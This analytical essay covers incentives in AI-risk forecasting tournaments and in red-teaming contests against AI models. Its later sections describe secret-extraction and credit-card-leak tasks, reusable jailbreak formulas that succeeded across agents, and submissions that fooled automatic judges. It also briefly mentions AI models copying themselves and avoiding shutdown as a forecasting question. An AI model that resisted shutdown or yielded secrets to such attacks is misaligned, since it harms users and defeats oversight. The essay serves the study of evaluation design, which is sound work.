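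In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) how the organisers rewarded participants. For short-range questions, they set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For long-range questions, they asked participants for their own forecast, a prediction of the superforecasters' answers and a prediction of the experts' answers, but paid only for the two predictions.

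This separation greatly reduced the incentive to slant answers strategically. Our forecaster could have entered 10 percent as her own view and 1 percent as her prediction of the panel without losing anything, but nobody paid her to get the 10 percent right. The tournament's best-known figures, the participants' own estimates of extinction risk, were therefore not rewarded for accuracy, though they came from people who had good reason to study the subject.

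According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers also paid a bonus to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what others would forecast. A reward for persuasion alone would favour anyone who could argue well, even for a number they didn't believe. Requiring accurate predictions of others' forecasts excludes persuaders who misread their audience, but it doesn't test whether they moved people towards the truth, which nobody can yet check for a question about 2100.

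The money changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar gives the median forecasts for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
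| AI experts best at predicting others (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The two groups also gave very different probabilities that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2.13 percent and the AI experts' was 12 percent.

The persuasion bonus may have failed because the format made persuasion difficult. In comments below the institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time their memory of the reasoning had faded. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, and many of the teammates' notes looked hasty. Another participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Karger found some exchanges excellent and others like an argument between ten-year-olds.

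Dropout also makes the lack of movement in opinions harder to interpret. A commenter on the announcement put the dropout rate at 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters. If the people most open to persuasion left early, the final figures understate how much discussion could change opinions. Karger considers this a big problem for measuring changes of opinion, but a smaller one for the overall estimates.

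How a question asks for a probability may matter more than any of the rewards. In the institute's separate public survey, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, estimated extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to this, but the organisers didn't test them.

### Why did the best predictors of others give lower risks?

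In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts thought extinction less likely. Among AI experts, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 3 percent for the whole group and 0.24 percent for the best predictors. If skill at predicting others reflects better judgment in general, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers.

That view has some merit, because predicting what a well-informed group will conclude requires understanding its arguments, including those one rejects. Hadshar also cites evidence that people who predict others well tend to be more accurate on short-range questions. The strong proponents of AI risk who overestimated everyone else's forecasts had at least misjudged how convincing others would find their case.

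But the score may have favoured people who already agreed with the majority. Suppose two people predict the superforecasters' median by writing down their own opinions, without considering what anyone else believes. One believes 0.5 percent and misses by about 0.1 percentage points, while the other believes 10 percent and misses by more than nine. The first looks far more perceptive. Participants can't have shaded their answers for money, because the organisers didn't pay anyone to lower their own forecast.

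The detailed scores support this explanation. Superforecasters did better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have had an advantage because they form a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. An advantage from this familiarity would be little evidence that they understand AI better.

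Projection doesn't explain all the results. People relying on it should predict best if their own estimates match their group's median, but the 16 superforecasters who predicted best gave 0.088 percent, well below their group's median. Still, the gap is only 0.3 percentage points, and the sample is small. A better test would look only at predictions of the AI experts' estimates. Projection would then favour people whose own estimates were near 3 percent, so if the best predictors still gave much lower figures, better understanding would become the more likely explanation.

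For now, agreement with the majority seems more likely than better judgment to explain why the best predictors of others' forecasts gave low risks, and an organiser who gave these predictors more weight would mostly be giving more weight to the consensus. The tournament's settled questions also suggest this, because accuracy on them was unrelated to estimates of long-term risk. If the low estimates came from better judgment, the people who gave them should probably have been more accurate on those questions too.

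### Comparing the forecasts with AI progress

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters did so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities that each group had given to the results that AI systems actually reached:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
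| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On climate technology, however, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters, though both groups were too optimistic. The experts predicted that clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Over all 38 settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

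The results give some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, because the superforecasters also expected slow progress. But the results don't show that 3 percent is closer to the truth, because someone can expect rapid progress and also expect people to keep AI under control.

A follow-up project tested whether events in the near future could settle the argument. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it brought together 22 people who disagreed even more sharply. One side put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. After 50 to 100 hours of work, they largely understood each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly changed. They also searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The participants estimated that even the best of these would close only about one percentage point of the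 25-point gap.

One such question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance by 2030, and said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened. So an organiser who pays well for accurate short-range forecasts may learn a lot about the next few years without learning much about which side is right about 2100.

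The two sides were closer on other matters. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, but under a reward tied to a single date it would appear as a 250-fold difference in risk.

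In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. They answer questions roughly once a month. Repeated surveys can show how the same people revise their views as AI advances, and their short-range forecasts can build up a record of accuracy much faster than a single tournament could. But forecasts about 2100 still can't be checked for decades, so an organiser who wants to pay for them has to choose between a flat fee and a score based on other people's answers.

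## Seeing others' answers and being seen

Forecasters on a public platform can usually see each other's forecasts. This gives a forecaster information, which she may use well or simply copy, and it also gives her a reputation to protect, because others can see her forecasts. An organiser can allow forecasters to see others' answers without being seen themselves, for example by showing the crowd's average but no names.

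Most experiments on herding (moving one's answer towards others' visible answers) used quiz questions or company earnings. One study below used Metaculus questions on many subjects, but none of these studies tested forecasts of AI catastrophe.

### How copying changes a group's error

Suppose four people predict what score, out of 100, the best AI model will get on a new safety test. They say 20, 30, 50 and 60, and the true score turns out to be 60. Their average is 40, so as a group they are 20 points too low. The table shows what happens if they see one another's answers and revise their own:

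| What people do | Answers | Average | Variance of answers | Average squared error of individuals | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 20, 30, 50, 60 | 40 | 250 | 650 | 400 |
| All move halfway to the average | 30, 35, 45, 50 | 40 | 62.5 | 462.5 | 400 |
| The same, but the person who said 60 stays put | 30, 35, 45, 60 | 42.5 | 131.25 | 437.5 | 306.25 |
| All move halfway to the person who said 20 | 20, 25, 35, 40 | 30 | 62.5 | 962.5 | 900 |

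In every row, the variance equals the difference between the last two columns, as it did for the forecaster who copied the group's average. When everyone moves halfway to the average, individual error typically falls, but the variance falls by the same amount and the group is still 20 points too low. Anyone relying on the group is arguably worse off, because the revised answers range from 30 to 50 and no longer include the truth, as the original range of 20 to 60 did.

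The last two rows show that the result depends on who changes their answer. The average improves if the most accurate person keeps theirs, but gets much worse if everyone follows someone who is badly wrong.

### Why experiments disagree

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested whether people copy each other's answers, using 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. The students answered six numerical questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, five times each. Between rounds they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing for the other two. They were paid for any answer within 40 percent of the truth, and more for closer answers, but not for agreeing with the others or beating them.

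Seeing others' answers made the students' own answers much less varied, but the group's combined answer did not become reliably more accurate. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the range of answers, as in the example above. Even so, the students became more confident.

Becker (2018) argues in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that this experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group. He describes a larger experiment, which he and his colleagues first published in 2017. In it, 1,360 people recruited online estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone answered each question three times and could win money for an accurate final answer. Some people worked alone. The others were placed in networks of 40 and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to between rounds. In 13 networks everyone had the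 same number of connections, and in another 13 one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else.

In the equal networks, the spread of answers fell by 43 percent and the average individual's error by 23 percent. The error of the group's median fell by 12 percent and that of its mean by 10 percent. People who worked alone improved by only 3 percent on average, and their combined answers did not reliably improve. In the networks with a central person, the group followed that person. The error of the mean fell by 43 percent when the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the group away.

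The equal networks improved because accurate people changed their answers less. They were already closer to their neighbours' average, which partly explains this, but Becker found that they moved less even after allowing for that. The same may not happen with forecasts of AI catastrophe. Someone who has counted sweets carefully has good reason to keep their answer, but someone who refuses to change a forecast for 2100 may be committed to a view without knowing more than anyone else.

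Becker notes that on yes-or-no questions, more confident people seem to be more accurate only when the majority is already right, so discussion could strengthen a majority's mistake. That is a reason to collect judges' votes separately when they decide whether a reported AI failure is genuine.

Whether interaction improves a group's answers also depends on the first answers. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the two above. Groups were more likely to improve after interacting when most first answers were low and a few were extremely high. In that situation, the few extreme answers distort a simple average, and giving one person extra influence can help because that person is unlikely to have given one of them. When the first answers were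 more symmetrical, groups did better if influence was evenly shared.

Forecasts of extinction from AI also tend to include many tiny numbers and a few large ones. An organiser can limit the effect of extreme answers by taking the median, without appointing a leader, but the median can't correct an error that most people share.

### Better forecasters, worse forecasts

Estimize, a website where finance professionals, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings, provides the best evidence from a working platform. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran experiments with the site in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, they hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users until those users had made their own. They paired each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see the others' forecasts.

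People who could see other participants' earnings forecasts were slightly more accurate individually, but their forecasts were about 11 percent less spread out. Across 103 earnings announcements, the average of the forecasts made blind, without seeing other participants' forecasts, was closer to the actual earnings 62 times. If hiding the forecasts made no difference, a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in 40. The blind forecasts were not completely independent, because everyone could still see what Wall Street analysts expected.

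In a pilot covering 13 of those companies, Da and Huang also compared people's blind forecasts with their revisions after seeing everyone else's. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Most of the differences were tiny, though. In the published figures, the blind average's errors were smaller by a total of 3.2 cents per share across the ten companies and larger by the same total across the two, so hiding the forecasts did not reduce the average error across all 13.

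These results suggest that the forecaster's and organiser's interests conflict. A platform that rewards individual accuracy encourages people to look at the crowd's answers, even when the score gives no bonus for copying. Forecasters who do so become slightly more accurate, but the organiser loses information that only they had. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* describes the same conflict in its title, but it is an experimental study of collective intelligence, not AI risk.

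Copying does less damage when people copy someone who knows more. *Understanding (Ir)rational Herding Online* (Dambanemuya, Wachs and Horvát, 2023) examined 27,624 loans on Prosper, a website where many small lenders jointly fund a borrower. When lenders followed others with good records, the loans they chose were more likely to be repaid. On Estimize, the users whose forecasts attracted the most attention were no more accurate than the rest. Da and Huang found that the final average still tended to move towards these users' forecasts and could retain their early mistakes. Organisers should therefore check that prominent forecasters are accurate before highlighting them.

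Seeing others' forecasts may also reduce the risk of a very bad result. In *Social Learning and the Accuracy-Risk Trade-off in the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Adjodah, Leng and colleagues (2020) asked 2,037 finance professionals to predict share, oil and gold prices over seven rounds. Each person made a forecast, saw a chart of other people's forecasts and recent prices, and revised their own forecast. Groups of forecasts that seemed more influenced by other people's were less accurate on average, but their accuracy varied less between rounds. They were more accurate than other groups in the round that ended with the Brexit vote, when markets were unusually uncertain. The researchers had to estimate how much each person had relied on others, and one such round is weak evidence about how people would forecast an AI crisis.

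### Hiding the crowd for a while

After the experiments, Estimize began hiding others' forecasts from every user until they had submitted their own. In the following year, its average forecast was more accurate than Wall Street's for 64.1 percent of announcements, up from 56.7 percent for the same companies before the experiments. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

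Metaculus instead hides the crowd forecast only for a question's first few days. Lehmann (2025), in *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*, notes that this may limit early groupthink but puts early forecasters at a disadvantage, since later ones have more information. The Metaculus rule also yields independent forecasts only from people who arrive during those days. Estimize's rule applies whenever someone arrives, so it is better suited to an AI question that stays open for ten years.

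Under either rule, forecasters can later see the crowd's forecasts and revise their own. Whether seeing others' answers helps seems to depend on when it happens. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* argues that seeing other people's votes improves a group's decision if everyone has first voted independently, and harms it otherwise. The 2022 tournament on existential risk also collected private forecasts before its teams began to talk.

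An organiser who records forecasts both before and after participants see each other's answers can publish the two averages side by side. If the averages differ, participants' written reasons may show whether they learned something or merely followed the crowd. Organisers can also score the first forecast separately, so that nobody is tempted to enter a careless number just to see the others. But no rule can stop people from looking up a well-known estimate elsewhere, and most people who forecast the risk of extinction from AI have already seen several.

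### What a reputation rewards

Lehmann writes that most forecasters on such platforms care more about reputation and prestige than about money. Reputation should reward accuracy, but it can also give forecasters a reason to stay close to the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) explain why in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*.

Suppose a forecaster predicts how many serious accidents AI systems will cause next year. Everyone expects about 10. Her own research, taken alone, points to 40, but it is rough, so she gives it a weight of one third and honestly expects

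10 + (40 − 10)/3 = 20.

When the true number is known, other people will judge how good her research was. If they assume that she reported honestly, a forecast of 20 will tell them that her research pointed to 40. But she thinks the true number will probably be closer to 20, so she expects her research to look poor. If she reports

10 + (20 − 10)/3 = 13.3,

they will conclude that her research pointed to 20. She can therefore seem better informed by moving towards the consensus, although this makes her forecast less accurate by her own judgment.

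Shading a forecast towards the consensus works only while other people take the forecast at face value. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, once people expect the shading, forecasts are no longer biased towards the consensus but become less precise, so a reader learns less from each forecast than the forecaster knows.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that a winner-takes-all prize pushes forecasters' predictions further apart, and public attention can act as such a prize. If people remember whoever correctly predicted a disaster and forget everyone who wrongly predicted one, a forecaster who thinks a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening may gain by saying it will happen. An unknown forecaster has less to lose by doing this than an established one.

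There are signs that being seen can lead people to conform, and also to try to stand out. In the Zurich experiment, Lorenz and colleagues found that students' first answers varied less on questions where others would see them than on questions answered without any exchange. They suggest that people may have felt uneasy about standing out, though the difference came mainly from questions about crime. Becker describes a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed less when they answered anonymously than when they could see one another. On Estimize, people usually moved towards the forecasts they saw. But when fewer than 15 people forecast a company's earnings, forecasts sometimes varied more among people who could see the others' forecasts than among those who could not. Da and Huang suggest that some people were trying to stand out.

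Forecasters have little to gain from a reputation for accuracy when the forecast is about 2100, but colleagues, employers and readers can react to the number immediately. Researchers may therefore feel pressure to give a high estimate if their colleagues worry about AI and a low one if their colleagues dismiss the danger. If so, publishing forecasters' names would make forecasts more similar within each community and widen the differences between communities.

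None of these experiments compared named with anonymous forecasts of AI risk, so the size of this effect is unknown. We can't estimate it from the 2022 tournament, because participants were mostly anonymous to their teammates throughout. To test it directly, researchers could tell a random half of a group of experts, before they answer, that their names will appear beside their forecasts. Until someone does this, organisers can hide names from the public and other participants but keep a private record for scoring. The drawback is that readers can't take a forecaster's expertise or interests into account.

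### When everyone asks the same AI

Forecasters who never see one another's answers can still make the same mistake if they all consult the same AI model. Suppose each person's forecast has a typical error of 10 percentage points. If 100 people make independent errors, their average has a typical error of only 1 point. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the figure is

10 × √(0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.6 points,

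and adding another 900 people reduces it only to about 4.5.

Using several models may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 settled Metaculus questions to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Although the models came from three different companies, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models are worth only about 1.2 independent ones.

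The error correlation probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes were the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never consulted the same source. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, but that range comes from other research and may not be comparable.

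Spiro then looked for signs that the models had influenced people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the answers that the three models later gave, but it had also moved towards the truth. After adjusting for the movement towards the truth, he estimated that a crowd forecast 10 points away from the models' average moved 0.2 points towards it, which chance could easily explain.

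This is weak evidence that AI models had no influence. The study had 23 percent statistical power, so it would miss a real effect as large as the estimate about three times in four. Spiro calculates that it would need about 500 such questions. The median that Metaculus publishes also may not move if only a minority of forecasters copy an AI. The comparison ends a few months after ChatGPT's release, so it is little evidence about forecasters who now use far better models every day.

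Those models may also give better forecasts, so consulting them could improve the crowd's accuracy even as it reduces diversity. The danger is greatest where the models make the same mistakes. Hiding the crowd forecast doesn't remove that danger, because everyone can still ask the same AI. Organisers could instead ask people for a forecast before they consult a model, and record which model they used.

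## What red-teaming contests reward, and what they find

Unlike forecasters, who answer the questions an organiser sets, red-teamers have to decide where to look. Contest rules influence that decision. Organisers list the harms that count, validators accept or reject each report, and a formula turns accepted reports into points and prizes.

The contests below tested real AI systems, mostly for existing faults such as bias, false claims and leaked data. None of the organisers gave similar groups different rewards and compared their reports, so we can see what people found under each set of rules but can only infer how much the rules affected their findings.

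### From an attempt to a score

In Adversarial Nibbler, the 2023 contest for finding harmful images, a participant typed a request and saw up to 12 images from five unnamed models. If one looked harmful, the participant could select it, describe what it showed, label the kind of harm and the group it affected, and submit it. Quaye and colleagues report that 214 people tried about 12,000 different requests and 88 of them submitted 1,518 images. One participant supplied 37 percent of the submissions and tried 7,161 requests, more than half of the total.

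Each of the five raters awarded 0.2 points only if the request seemed safe and the image unsafe, and many submissions met only one of these conditions. In about 1,070 submissions, fewer than three raters called the image safe. But in about 600 of these, fewer than three raters called the request safe, so the participant could earn at most 0.4 points. Only about 470 submissions, or 31 percent, met both conditions by this measure. Raters also found requests harder to judge than images, correctly judging about 82 percent of requests and 92 percent of images on test items with known answers.

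The creativity score that multiplied these points was the sum of several bonuses. Participants got 0.5 if their requests included few near-duplicates. Requests on unusually varied subjects earned 0.1, and so did unusually varied descriptions of the images. Reporting many kinds of harm earned only 0.05, as did covering many affected groups. For a participant with 100 points before the multiplier, avoiding near-duplicates added 50 points and reporting many kinds of harm added five.

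The score therefore discouraged repeated wording much more than it encouraged a wider range of harms. Fifteen people earned the bonus for variety of harms by reporting at least three kinds at least twice each. The organisers counted the participants' own labels, whether or not raters agreed with them. They had told participants which factors would count, but anyone who didn't know the weights could not have tailored submissions precisely to the score.

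### Paying for agreement

Participants labelled about 55 percent of their submissions as sexually explicit. The table compares their labels with those of the raters:

| Kind of harm | Labelled by participants | By at least one rater | By at least two | By at least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
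| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 14 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 278 | 98 | 38 |

A submission could have several labels. The raters' columns cover all submissions, so the three images that a majority labelled as stereotypes may not be among the participants' 407.

A score based on agreement gives people a reason to avoid contested harms. If five raters consider the requests safe, a sexual image that all of them think is unsafe earns 1 point, but a stereotype that only one of them recognises earns 0.2.

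This is an inference from the formula, because the organisers used the same one throughout and there is no other to compare it with. Participants still reported stereotypes 407 times, so the formula did not stop them. Points also depended on whether raters thought the image unsafe, not on whether they agreed about the kind of harm, so a participant could get full points for an image labelled as a stereotype even if the raters objected to something else in it. Sexual images may have been common because the models produced them readily, or because the most active participant concentrated on them.

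Rewarding any report that even one rater supports would protect minority opinions, but it would also reward reports that a rater supported by mistake. If each rater wrongly applied the stereotype label to 2 percent of images, independently of the others, about 146 of the 1,518 submissions would get the label from at least one rater, close to the 150 in the table. The same error rate would produce only about six images with two or more such labels, but there were 22, so some of the agreement was probably real. An organiser could send any report with one supporter to a second panel that knows the affected group well.

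The rewards may also have affected who took part. The organisers offered a leaderboard place and a chance to publish, so they aimed their publicity at academics. They ran six events at colleges, including Harvard and Carnegie Mellon. They estimate from website visits that 57.5 percent of participants were in North America, and they found no sign that anyone in Africa had entered a request. They later began a campaign to recruit people in sub-Saharan Africa.

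### Different prices for different harms

The organisers of the 2023 red-teaming contest at DEF CON set the points for each task before the contest began. According to their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with AI models on 21 tasks. Michigan Public reported that getting a model to show bias against a group earned 50 points, while getting it to give false political history or defame a celebrity earned 20.

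The extra points don't seem to have attracted many more people. Participants held 773 and 720 conversations on the two tasks about prejudice against groups, at least one of which was presumably worth 50 points, compared with 741 and 566 on the two 20-point tasks. But the organisers probably gave more points for harder tasks, so the extra points may only have made up for a lower chance of success. A hard task can also take one person several conversations, so these counts don't show how many people chose it.

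The most popular task was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, with 2,350 conversations. It had one correct answer, and participants could tell at once whether they had found it. A student who had never used AI before told Michigan Public that he had just taken first place on the leaderboard after solving it. The least popular task, with 191 conversations, was to show that a model treated a minority and a majority inconsistently because it was overcorrecting for bias. Participants had to present the model's answers about both groups. Showing that a model behaved harmfully in another language but not in English also required a comparison, and drew only 414 conversations.

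Five tasks asked for false statements that judges could check on Wikipedia. They covered citizens' rights, the law, economics, politics and the reputations of well-known people. Together they drew 2,554 conversations, barely more than the credit card task alone.

Checking answers against Wikipedia is quick, but it favours errors about subjects Wikipedia covers. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, interviewed a DEF CON participant who had asked a model about her small home town in India and got only a general answer. A false answer about such a place could mislead the people who live there, but a judge might find nothing on Wikipedia to check it against.

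Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and judges accepted 2,702, or 42.3 percent. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39 percent, which would be right if the total were about 5,950. The organisers may have left out about 430 submissions that hadn't been graded yet, but they don't give a denominator. Their average of 3.82 conversations per person doesn't match their totals either, which imply 7.8. They called the figures initial data, and the rates are best treated as approximate.

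The top three participants each won a graphics processor worth $4,500:

| Place | Points | Submitted | Accepted | Points per accepted submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 510 | 24 | 21 | 24 |
| Second | 440 | 21 | 19 | 23 |
| Third | 360 | 27 | 18 | 20 |

All three had higher acceptance rates than the contest as a whole, with about nine in ten submissions accepted for the first two. The winner averaged 24 points per success, so they can't have relied mainly on 50-point tasks. Someone who spent the whole contest documenting one subtle case of prejudice would have earned about 50 points, far too few for a prize. To win, participants needed many reports that judges would readily accept.

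### Paying for evidence about one model

The organisers of the 2024 DEF CON contest wanted fewer and better-documented findings. Participants tested one model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, a finding counted as a flaw if the model's behaviour significantly contradicted its model card, a document describing how the model should behave. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, participants also had to show that the bad behaviour was statistically likely. Human judges spent the whole weekend reading the reports.

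The card stated, for example, that the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A participant who suspects that the true figure is 90 percent might ask 20 such questions and find that the model answers two. That proves little, because a model that refuses 95 percent of such questions would still answer two or more out of 20 about a quarter of the time. The same model would answer 30 or more out of 300 less than one time in 1,000, so that result would be much stronger evidence against the card.

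In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for the best single submission, described how the rules changed his approach. He first looked for a single case of dangerous advice, and earned a bounty for it after judges advised him on how to improve his report. On the second day, the organisers added a higher tier for substantial flaws backed by hundreds of samples. Unsure of the difference, he asked an organiser, who pointed him to articles on reporting flaws. He then stopped looking for isolated failures and started looking for uses that the model card should have warned against.

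He chose legal advice, which the model's safeguards should have prevented it from giving. The model readily gave it and described laws that did not exist. His first report on the problem contained eight test questions. The judges told him he was close to a high-tier bounty but needed 20, so he wrote 12 more. The developers then warned in the model card that the AI might accidentally give professional advice and could not replace a qualified professional.

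In the 2023 contest, participants could complete a task by making a model invent one US law. In 2024, a report of similar behaviour won the top prize because it showed how often the behaviour happened and why it made the model unsuitable for a class of uses. Shea-Blymyer's account is good evidence that tiered bounties and quick feedback can change what one person looks for. But he was a researcher at CSET, and a participant who knew less about AI or statistics might have given up when the requirements rose.

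The 2024 rules also excluded some findings. On the second day, the organisers began requiring submissions in English because judges had trouble grading samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean. A participant who found a fault that appeared only in Korean could no longer report it directly, even with strong evidence. Testing one model in depth also prevented anyone from learning whether other models had the same flaw.

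### How prize rules should affect diversity

To compare prize rules, suppose a participant has ten hours to spend. A familiar failure takes one hour to find, and validators always accept it. An unfamiliar one takes five hours, and validators accept half of those reports. If each accepted report pays $10, the participant can expect $100 from looking for familiar failures or $10 from looking for unfamiliar ones. If the organiser instead pays $200 for only the first report of each kind of failure, and others have already reported the familiar kinds, the participant can expect nothing from familiar failures and $200 from unfamiliar ones. A bounty of $10 for minor faults and $150 for serious ones would favour unfamiliar failures only if they were also serious. If a single prize goes to whoever has the most accepted reports, a participant with one unfamiliar failure loses to a rival with ten familiar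 ones.

Real contests combine these rules. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which some teams designed protections for a secret held by an AI model and others tried to extract it. Attackers ranked highest by extracting the most secrets in the fewest attempts, and the top three won cash and travel grants. Teams could practise without limit before the scored attempts began.

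This scoring gave the 65 attacking teams a reason to try many targets, and on average each tried about 18 of the 44 protections. But many of their conversations began the same way. The first 20 characters of the 137,063 conversations included only 6,402 distinct openings, and the 5,461 successful conversations had only 408. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that many teams started from a common structure and varied it. That strategy makes sense when practice carries no penalty and one good approach can defeat several protections. However, openings are a rough measure of repetition, since two conversations can begin identically and then diverge.

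The scoring for protections shows why validating entries matters as much as the prize. The protection that the fewest attackers defeated ranked highest, so a team could have won by making the model refuse every request. The organisers therefore tested whether each model still answered ordinary questions, and accepted only 44 of the 72 protections submitted.

In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, in a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, write that the organisers rewarded speed, being the first to succeed, and quantity, including total successes. Several leaderboards were meant to encourage different strategies and levels of skill. The organisers also added new tasks each week, which gave latecomers a new chance at the prizes for first success.

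Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The 44 scenarios and 22 models allowed at most 968 combinations, so each combination had at least 64 successes on average. Most successes therefore repeated failures that someone had already demonstrated. Repetition is useful for showing how easily a model fails, but the organiser learns little from it about new kinds of harm.

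Zou and colleagues also grouped the successful attempts by similarity and found clusters of nearly identical wording that worked in at least five tasks and on at least two models. A participant could therefore collect many successes with one formula. They did not compare people who pursued different prizes, so we can't tell from the results whether the extra leaderboards increased variety. To build a test set afterwards, they took at most five attempts for each combination of task and model, which spread the set across tasks and models regardless of which ones participants had preferred.

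Because there were so many attempts, the organisers relied on automatic judges. Participants could appeal a limited number of times a day, first to a stronger AI model and then to a human. Appeals could correct unfair rejections, but participants had no reason to appeal against undeserved successes. Zou and colleagues examined some accepted submissions by hand and found several that satisfied the automatic judge without doing what the task required. They used a stricter judge when choosing attempts for the test set.

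The table sets out the likely effects of each rule and what the organisers or researchers measured:

| Prize rule | Contest | Likely effect on diversity | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total points | DEF CON 2023 | Favours many quick, easily accepted reports | Conversations per task |
| Most successes in the fewest attempts | Debenedetti and colleagues | Spreads effort over targets but encourages reuse of one approach | Distinct openings and targets |
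| Number of successes | Zou and colleagues | Encourages repetition of whatever works | Similarity of all successes together |
| First success | Zou and colleagues | Moves people towards unsolved tasks | No separate result |
| Several leaderboards | Zou and colleagues | Gives people with different skills a chance to win | No separate result |
| Larger bounties for serious, well-documented flaws | DEF CON 2024 | Produces fewer, deeper reports | One winner's account |

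A prize for the first success in each category encourages contestants to search only as widely as the organiser's list of categories. If the list has one entry for "bias", the first person to report any kind of bias takes the prize, and everyone else has less reason to look for other kinds. Dividing the entry by language and affected group would create more prizes, but the organiser would have to know in advance which groups to include. Judges could instead decide whether each finding is new, as the experts in OpenAI's 2025 contest did. That allows for findings the organiser didn't expect, but it creates more work and more disputes.

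### Instructions can change the results too

An organiser's instructions can influence what people find, even if the prizes stay the same. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 used human testers and 190 used software. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some covered any harmful behaviour, while others defined one risk in detail.

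They then ran a simulation to test the effect of instructions. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including the 2025 agent contest, and had an AI model rewrite each set for three areas of risk: physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy. The model wrote three versions for each area, naming the risk broadly, more narrowly or with a specific example. This produced 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker used each set to make 100 attempts against each of five models, or 22,500 attempts in all. Another AI judged the answers, and 20,812 gave usable results.

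The success rate depended on the instructions:

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

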